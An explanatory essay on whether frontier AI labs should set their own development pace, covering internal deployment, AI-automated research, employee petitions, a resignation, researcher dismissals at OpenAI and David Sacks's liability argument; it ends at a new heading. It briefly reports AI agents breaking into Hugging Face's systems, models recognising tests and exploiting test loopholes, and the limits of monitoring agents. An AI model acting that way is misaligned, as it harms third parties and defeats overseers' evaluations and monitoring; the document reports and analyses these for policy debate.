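# Should AI companies set their own pace? Company incentives and employee calls for outside rules

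## Who decides how fast AI models are built and released

A few companies, known as frontier labs, train AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Each lab decides when to train a stronger model, when to use it and when to sell access to it, usually without needing anyone's permission. People inside and outside the industry now dispute whether the labs should have the final say in these decisions, or whether someone with power over the labs should.

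### Training, internal use and release

Developing a new model consists of training and testing it. The lab starts with a large training run, for which it assembles a very large computer and a very large body of text. The model learns to predict the next fragment of that text (a token). Further training follows, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success.

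According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), humans at the company still judge which ideas to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. They decide to train a model knowing little about what it will be able to do. Their main gauge is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen before, with lower scores being better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the logarithm of that score for several generations of models. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in written steps, and the newest models, below 0.8, have powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Drops of roughly a tenth came with quite different abilities, and Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand that these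 abilities would appear at those scores. A lab can track the score during training, but it has to test the resulting model to learn what it can do.

Outsiders see almost nothing of a training run in progress. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, partly because the runs use general-purpose inputs. A data centre that trains a new model looks much like one that serves customers.

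Once a model works, the lab can deploy it, meaning put it to use. The lab may release the model to customers or the public, or keep it inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. An example would be a coding assistant that a lab's engineers use for months before anyone can buy it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) cites mounting evidence that frontier labs already use models this way, sometimes for a long time before release.

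The company also decides when to start using a model internally, though there may be no particular day on which it does. Kwon and Casper describe how a model can pass gradually from an experiment to something the staff rely on, gaining tools and permissions as it does. The lab knows more at this stage than it did before training because it can test the model, but the results become outdated as the model changes. Engineers may keep training it on the company's own code, connect it to other systems or split it into variants, and each change can look too minor to justify another assessment. Internal models also tend to run with fewer safeguards. Labs often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and they can let an internal system write experimental code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do.

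The internal use that matters most for pace is research on the next model. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company's model Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". A product on the market generates user reports, independent research and press coverage. Internal use generates none of these, so outsiders depend on what the lab chooses to disclose, unless an employee speaks up or something goes visibly wrong. Even within a lab, people look at only a small fraction of what happens. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week from its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and sends about 50 of them to humans.

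Regulators in other dangerous industries begin oversight before a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper point to US nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and to drug companies, which must give the regulator detailed trial protocols before and during testing.

Release is the most visible decision a lab makes about a model, and the best informed, because by then the lab has tested the model and often used it for some time. Even so, dangerous abilities can escape notice. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in the tests. In an earlier *International AI Safety Report* update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their safeguards when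 they could not rule out that new models would help someone make biological weapons. That may well have been the right decision, but the companies themselves decided how much doubt was acceptable.

If a legislature required an outside auditor to approve every model before release, a lab could still train a model and keep it in-house. Its staff could use that model to write code and run experiments for a stronger successor, then use the successor to build a third. The lab's best model would have improved twice without the lab breaking the rule or the auditor seeing any of the models.

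Kwon and Casper found nearly this gap in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025. The bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not apply to a model that stays in that custody. It would also require developers to hand over code and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) on request, but officials can only request material from a company they know to be covered. Drafters can write rules that cover more than release, and laws in California and New York do require some reporting on internal use.

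### Pacing, promises and rules

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping. For example, the labs could agree to wait six months between large training runs. A pause is a temporary stop to a stated activity. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of OpenAI's other research continued, so a pause in one activity may do little to slow the overall pace.

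Much of the argument is about what kind of obligation a lab has to be cautious. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law enforces as such. For instance, Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Such evaluators are known as embedded evaluators.

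A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to research environments with higher security because of preliminary evidence that the model might have "critical" cyber capabilities under that framework. The framework did affect the company's work, but OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, judged the evidence and chose the response.

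An outside rule is a requirement that a company did not write and cannot waive, and that a government or another body with legal powers enforces. California's SB 53, for example, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. A company's own safety framework may be stricter on paper than a law, but the company can change it when it becomes inconvenient.

### Costs that fall on other people

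Economists use the word externality for a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. A tannery that empties its waste into a river saves money at the expense of people who fish downstream. If a criminal uses a newly released model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear much of the loss, though they had no say in the release.

Suppose a release earns a lab $100 million and causes $300 million of damage, of which the lab pays $50 million. The lab comes out $50 million ahead, while everyone taken together is $200 million worse off. The lab therefore has a financial reason to release the model rather than wait, even if nobody there is reckless.

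Some people who work on these systems think they could do far more damage than a company could pay for. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. That is one researcher's personal estimate, and it can't be checked against experience. But whatever the probability, nearly all the people at risk are outside the company.

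AI also benefits people outside the labs. If it speeds up the search for a medicine, patients gain far more than the lab earns, and a delay harms them. Amodei, who wants more regulation than there is now, concedes in an essay on AI policy that regulating a product can reduce its benefits and discourage innovation. The existence of an externality therefore does not settle whether labs move too fast, which depends on how the harms and benefits to others compare and on how much a delay would reduce the harms.

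### AI that does AI research

The pace of development became a pressing question in 2026 because labs reported that AI was doing a growing share of their own research. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. By August, according to Raj, Anthropic rated Claude as "leading" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means the model completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. In OpenAI's research organisation, agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' total working time.

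An AI system could eventually design and build its own successor, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Well before then, each model could help developers build the next one sooner. A company's decision to use a model internally would then affect the pace of development more than its decision to release it.

All these figures are self-reported, and the companies have reasons to look advanced. Anthropic published its code figure while preparing to go public, at a valuation that Fortune (2026) put at almost $1 trillion. METR (2026), an outside organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found faults in similar evidence when it examined an Anthropic risk report. It recommended a bigger sample and more granular answer options for the company's staff survey on AI use, and found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

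The companies' own data give evidence that writing code several times faster does not make research several times faster. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Anthropic concedes that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, and reports that human review of the new code has become a bottleneck.

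A later METR investigation, which had deep access to Anthropic, gives a less self-interested estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its central finding that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR says most of the acceleration is probably due to AI doing AI research. This is better evidence than a company's count of its own code, though the range is wide and the public version omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

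Such access is rare. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, public information on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that labs disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply and who oversees them.

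### Where the two sides part

Industry leaders publicly disagree about who should set the pace of AI development. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Amodei called in September 2026 for government regulation and a broader slowdown, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own. OpenAI does, however, want a requirement that it and other companies publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, more than 1,350 employees signed a July 2026 statement on managing the speed of development.

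Supporters of outside rules argue that a lab will not be cautious enough on its own, because it bears only part of the harm it can cause and falls behind rivals whenever it waits. They want a body with legal powers to check the labs' decisions and, where necessary, to slow all the labs at once.

Opponents of outside rules argue that the risk of lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation already gives labs strong reasons to be careful, and that any lab that wants to slow down can. They expect outside rules to let officials who know less than the labs make the decisions, to delay useful products and to favour the largest firms, which can best afford to comply.

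They part on five points:

1. how much of the harm from a bad decision a lab would itself pay for;
2. whether labs have kept their voluntary commitments;
3. what labs did when caution became costly;
4. whether labs can slow down together without the state;
5. what outside rules would add to the care labs already take, and what those rules would cost.

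## What employees of AI companies have asked for

Some of the strongest pressure for outside checks comes from current and former lab employees, whose demands have grown over time. In June 2024 a small group asked AI companies for the freedom to warn the public. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down later if necessary. After a researcher resigned in protest that September, some staff began urging their own executives to pause now. Press coverage often treats these demands as the same, though a person could easily support the first and oppose the last.

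### The right to warn

Thirteen people signed the letter of 4 June 2024. According to Time, eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company who gave his name.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) says that AI companies know things the public does not about what their systems can do and how well their protections work. At the time, the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with anyone else. The signatories did not expect all the companies to volunteer it, because "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They also did not think that specially designed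 corporate governance, such as control by a nonprofit board, would be enough to change this.

Employees were among the few people who could hold a lab to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the lab. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little help because those laws focus on illegal activity, and an engineer who thought her company had tested a model too hastily would have had nothing illegal to report.

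The signatories asked companies to commit to four things:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by withholding shares or other benefits they have already earned;
- to give staff a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
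- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee might decide too quickly that the other routes have failed. The signatories limited this request by agreeing that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first.

A company could grant all four requests without training models any more slowly. The signatories wanted more people to know about the risks, and left governments and the public to decide how to respond. They did not try to show how strong the financial incentives are.

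### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a seven-sentence statement published on 28 July 2026, employees appealed to the US government instead. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, reprints it in full. Almost anybody could agree with the first sentence, which says that AI could make the future dramatically better but that nothing guarantees it will.

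In the second and third sentences, the signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories find it hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but see "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. This claim is modest enough that someone who thinks a runaway acceleration is unlikely but possible can accept it.

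The signatories conclude from this that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

The fifth sentence says the labs might not take that time on their own because each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If one lab waited six months while its rivals carried on, it would lose ground and the rivals' models would arrive anyway. Opponents reply that a company that believed in the danger could simply stop. The sixth sentence adds that the world has no technical or governance tools for slowing the whole frontier at once.

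The signatories make their only request in the last sentence, where they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not define these tools. A technical tool might be a way to check from outside whether a data centre is training a new model. A governance tool might be an agreement on what would trigger a slowdown and who would declare it. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, wrote beside her signature that the idea needs much more clarity.

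Nothing in the statement would slow a lab down today. It specifies no date, threshold or regulator, and includes no draft law. The government could grant the request in full by funding research and diplomacy while every training run continued. The headline of Gold's CNN article, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown in AI development*, therefore overstates the request.

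People close to the statement describe its purpose differently. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic who signed, later wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the intent of the letter. The 70 comments that signatories left on the website contain support for both accounts:

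- David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, is afraid of every path he can see that does not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future.
- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet, but wants the option to slow down.
- Danny Sawyer of Google expects pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful. He signed because he would rather have a planned attempt than a sudden one in a crisis.
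- Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now.
- John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, would like the labs to start designing mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved.

The signatories agree on the request but on little else, so their signatures are not evidence that they support any particular rule.

### Who signed it

The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from the day it appeared, contains 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic staff made up 533 of the signatories, OpenAI staff 330, Google staff 191 and Meta staff 62. The total reached 1,224 the next day and was 1,324 when the software developer Simon Willison noted it on 2 August.

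The signatories include Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing, according to thezvi.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google did not immediately respond.

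Sam Altman also said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This makes the petition less independent than a list of employees suggests. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic probably risked little by signing, because their employers supported it. The 2024 signatories, by contrast, had accused the companies of avoiding oversight, and nearly half of them hid their names.

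### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July as an Anthropic employee. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned. He was 27 and had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the large initial training run.

Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes Coxon's thread at length. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability). He said the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in public.

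He wrote that OpenAI carries on because many people there have not grasped what is at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had grasped it, but carry on because they believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must get there first.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving after four months. Staff must stay six months before their first shares vest, or become theirs to keep. He told Axios, in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still holds equity in OpenAI.

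In the same interview he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would happen later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". He was warning about incentives he had worked under and did not report any particular misconduct.

His proposals went further than the July statement. He thought that "warning shots" like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between US labs to pace development more viable. He did not think these agreements would be enough to prevent a global race, and thought that preventing one might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Under such a ban, somebody would have to define what counts as an improvement in capability and check that labs had stopped making them. The July signatories wanted governments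 to start developing tools for that kind of check.

Evan Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct, and in the same post estimated the chance of extinction at more than 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that many serious researchers put the figure far lower.

Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. This received less attention than the percentage, but it is better evidence, because Hubinger's job requires him to know the state of Anthropic's alignment research, while nobody knows the true chance of extinction.

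### Staff organising and the dismissals at OpenAI

Coxon's post set off discussions among staff at several labs. A dozen employees described them to The New York Times, whose report appeared in The Irish Times. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues. Six of the dozen said some workers were now urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. These workers were asking their own companies to act at once, without waiting for a government. Within days Amodei published an essay that also called for a slower pace.

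Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged people who kept their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage. That leverage presumably comes from the labs' dependence on a limited number of skilled researchers, and it weakens if a lab can dismiss the organisers with little disruption to its work.

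On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

The researchers disputed this on 8 October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR while it examined the attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to KJZZ's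 *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

The three also wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They urged the company to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its safety researchers and external ones.

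OpenAI replied the next day in a statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints in full. The company said its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that it does not dismiss people for raising safety concerns. It agreed with the researchers about monitoring and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

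Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right, because OpenAI gave no details of the breach and the researchers could only infer the company's motives. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers' letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. If so, the dispute may be partly about what counts as sensitive and who decides. The signatories of the 2024 letter also left open who decides. They wanted staff to be free to approach independent experts as long as they protected trade secrets, but did not name anyone to judge whether an employee had done so.

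The dismissals may discourage others from speaking up even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Wang wrote that staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups now know that they "could be next, without being told why". Outsiders learn much of what they know about unreleased models from such employees.

David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in late September and then wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous. That month six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Under the 308-word document, labs are to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. "This is no substitute for hard law," Robinson said of the self-policing approach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry*. He added that the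 time between model generations is now "measured in weeks". That strengthens his case for urgency, but it also means several generations could appear while a legislature debates a bill.

### How much the testimony is worth

Employees are good witnesses to what happens inside a lab. Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote beside his signature that a year earlier he had written his own code, but that he now gives Claude high-level instructions and it runs the experiments. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining there, reported that models do more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. Both men were describing their own jobs. Inside knowledge helps much less when colleagues predict human extinction, because those predictions are about systems that nobody has built yet.

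Many also speak against their financial interest, since a slower pace could reduce the value of their shares. Some critics suspect instead that warnings of enormous danger help the companies by making their technology seem powerful. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and some critics thought their chief executives' calls for a slowdown were meant to please investors. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon well, because he left before he owned any Anthropic shares, but it is harder to dismiss for people who kept their jobs and equity.

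The signatories selected themselves. thezvi reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on 28 July with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The roughly 96% of staff who had not signed did not necessarily disagree, since the statement had been public for less than a day and many may not have seen it. Staff at all three companies work on similar technology, so the fivefold gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind probably partly reflects whom each company hires and what its staff talk about. Anthropic has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety, which attracts people who are already worried.

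The same difficulty affects Marks's claim that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Senior people may be more worried because they see more, but at a company whose founders set out to build AI more safely than others, early worry may also be why they are senior.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, criticizes the alarm about AI. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalls that a former OpenAI engineer was certain in 2023 that the company was only months away from runaway self-improvement. The forecast was wrong, despite the engineer's sincerity and inside access. That is a reason to ask what insiders have observed before accepting their predictions, though it does not refute later predictions, which rest on much more capable systems.

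The attention Coxon received is not evidence for his claims either. Fortune (2026) notes that people more senior than him had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Nathan Lambert writes on Interconnects that the story spread largely because "fear sells".

Some evidence suggests that the worry extends beyond a few companies. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. These are opinions from a four-year-old survey, but a culture of alarm inside Anthropic would not explain them.

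Executives' signatures should be considered separately, because signing a petition may be the most a junior engineer can do, whereas Amodei can stop a training run at Anthropic. His signature is consistent with continuing to train models if he believes that a pause by one lab would achieve little while the others continued, as the statement implies. But it didn't commit Anthropic to anything, and what the company does when caution conflicts with its commercial interests is better evidence of how seriously its leaders take the danger.

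Only some of the employees' demands would need a new law, and the best-known one would not restrict any company by itself.

| Demand | Date | Who asked | What it would bind | Does it need a law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to warn about risks without retaliation | 4 June 2024 | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Companies' contracts and their treatment of staff | No, though a law would make it enforceable |
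| US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing | 28 July 2026 | 1,134 employees at first, 1,324 by 2 August | No company; it asks the US government to act | Not to develop the tools; probably to impose a slowdown with them |
| Pacing agreements between US labs | September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | The labs that agree | Not necessarily |
| A temporary ban on improving model capabilities, if needed to stop a global race | September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | All developers, in several countries | Yes, for any developer that does not agree |
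| A pause until proper safeguards exist | September 2026 | Staff at several labs, to their executives | Each company's own development | No |
| Continued work with outside researchers, models that people can monitor, and open discussion of safety | 8 October 2026 | Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang | OpenAI | No |
| Hard law in place of self-policing | October 2026 | David Robinson | The frontier labs | Yes |

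## The case that companies already have reason to be careful

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay asking the leading labs to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman agreed with him. David Sacks replied on X the next day, "People may be surprised by my response: go ahead." Sacks is a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and now helps lead President Trump's council of science and technology advisers. His post, which Townhall (2026) reproduces, contains most of the case against new rules for the labs. Sacks thinks self-interest gives the labs enough reason to be careful, so his argument doesn't depend on their good intentions.

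### The argument in Sacks's post

The post is a polemic, but the argument inside it has five steps:

1. If a lab's product enables a truly damaging cyberattack, the lab faces massive product liability, the legal duty of a maker to pay for harm caused by a defective product.
2. Customers avoid models that act unpredictably or exceed their permissions.
3. Caution is therefore good business, even for a lab that cares only about profit.
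4. OpenAI and Anthropic lead the field, so they can slow it down without anyone's permission.
5. A lab that will slow down only in return for the rules it favours therefore looks as though it is seeking an advantage.

Liability is meant to make companies pay for the harm they cause other people. In the earlier example, a lab earned $100 million from a release and paid only $50 million of the $300 million in damage. If it had to pay for all of the damage, it would lose $200 million. A lab that foresaw this would hold the model back without being ordered to. It could also look for a cheaper precaution, such as selling to fewer customers at first, which a regulator with a fixed checklist might not consider.

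Product liability is an outside rule, since the labs did not write it and courts enforce it. Sacks is therefore relying on the law as well as the market. He wants courts to act after a harm occurs, while supporters of new rules want officials to be able to act before one does.

He also objects to "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". If official approval protected a lab from lawsuits, the lab would have less reason to look for dangers the official test missed. According to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头：你们自己得保证产品安全 别老想着靠政府* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Bloomberg report, Sacks said that labs have a basic duty to make safe products and should not trade it for exemptions from liability or antitrust law. On liability, he agreed with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, under President Biden. She had written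 that AI companies could face civil or even criminal cases for releasing unsafe technology. People who want tough enforcement can accept this part of his argument.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a post on 15 September that people would not want agents that ignore their instructions, and that trust and alignment would increasingly decide which models succeed (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Someone who gives an agent access to their email and bank account is likely to be the first victim if it misbehaves.

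Meta's personal agent, Muse, has some of the safeguards this reasoning would predict, which a company could build purely to sell more subscriptions. In an interview covered by The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*, Zuckerberg said the agent cannot see the user's passwords and at first can only read email. He said separate agents watch for attempts to hijack it and call for human review before a login or payment.

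But customers give a lab no reason to stop them from harming other people. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers also wants a model that does what he asks. That leaves legal liability as the lab's incentive to protect the hospital. The case is strongest when labs face both incentives, losing customers if their models don't follow instructions and being penalized in court if their models help someone cause harm.

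Sacks argued that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and Anthropic had a commercial reason to trade some capability for models that behave predictably. If he was right, the labs could care mainly about money, as their critics say, and still have reason not to be reckless. Companies may also be able to make money by selling safety to others. Townhall's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026) cites a platform for containing and monitoring AI agents that the chipmaker Nvidia announced in September. It adds that an unsafe lab would also face investor backlash and lose public trust.

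Sacks argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can slow down because their market share, revenue growth and model capability give them a duopoly. He also cites their claim that their lead is widening because AI now speeds up their research. A lab with a large lead can be careful with less risk of being overtaken. If it is six months ahead of its nearest rival, it could spend three months on safety work and still be in front.

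How long a slowdown this argument supports depends on how far American labs are ahead of China. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, reported that Sacks estimated the lead in June at only six to nine months. Sacks wrote in September that China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. If he is right on both points, American labs could slow down for a few months and stay ahead, but a year's delay would lose them the lead he wants to protect.

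Sacks's argument ends by questioning the labs' motives. If they do not simply slow down, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season ploy. Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. For instance, an approval process could burden a start-up more than a lab with hundreds of lawyers. Vice President JD Vance voiced a similar suspicion, saying that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

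This accusation is much weaker than the rest of the argument. A lab may ask for rules first because it sincerely believes that slowing down alone would achieve nothing while its rivals carried on. A company's selfish motive also doesn't make a rule bad, since the rule may still protect the public.

Sacks has his own financial interests in AI. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, says his firm holds stakes in many AI start-ups and in Elon Musk's SpaceX. Some administration officials privately looked into whether he could profit by blocking regulation. The same report says Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator by taking their concerns to Trump. Companies lobby on both sides, so the argument has to be judged on its claims about labs' incentives and abilities.

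### Having a motive and having the power

Whether a lab has a motive to be careful is a separate question from whether it has the power to slow the field. It has the motive if it would lose more than it gained by being careless, and it has the power if the rest of the field would slow down when it did. A small lab might have every reason to be careful but no effect on anyone else's pace, while a dominant lab might be able to slow everyone down but see no profit in doing so.

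Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to the employees' July statement by arguing only that the signers had the power to stop. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. This is a fair challenge to Amodei, who signed the statement, but a much weaker one to the engineers who signed, since most of them cannot halt a training run.

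Sinofsky's reply also does little to reassure the public. It may show that the executives who signed don't fear the technology as much as they say, or that they fear it but find stopping too expensive. Either way, they may not stop just because they can. Sacks's claims about liability and customers are meant to explain why they would.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a similar argument to Sinofsky's on Fox News on 20 September. He said that a company that truly believes it is building something unsafe should just stop, and does not need anyone to force it. The remarks appear in 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Business Insider report. Because this approach depends on the company's own belief, a lab that has overlooked a problem, or convinced itself there is none, would carry on.

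Altman has said OpenAI already does something like this. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," he told CNBC on 29 September, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). If that is accurate, a leading lab can skip a training run without a law or an agreement with its rivals. However, Altman did not say which models OpenAI had decided not to train or how long it would wait.

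Stopping one lab is different from slowing the field, but Sacks sometimes treats them as the same. He told CBS News that labs unable to make their products safe "should step aside for people who can do that", according to The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside*. If OpenAI stepped aside and a more competent rival took over its customers and researchers, AI might become safer without slowing down. Replacing a lab makes sense if the danger comes from its poor engineering, but it would not help if every lab still lacks a plan for aligning superintelligence, as Evan Hubinger says Anthropic does.

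Sacks thinks the risks are manageable. In the same interview, he said, "I do not want to stop. I want to proceed safely," and described the public alarm as a panic. He supports a slowdown only if the labs have seen something frightening, and he seems to doubt that they have.

### Trump, Zuckerberg and the founders

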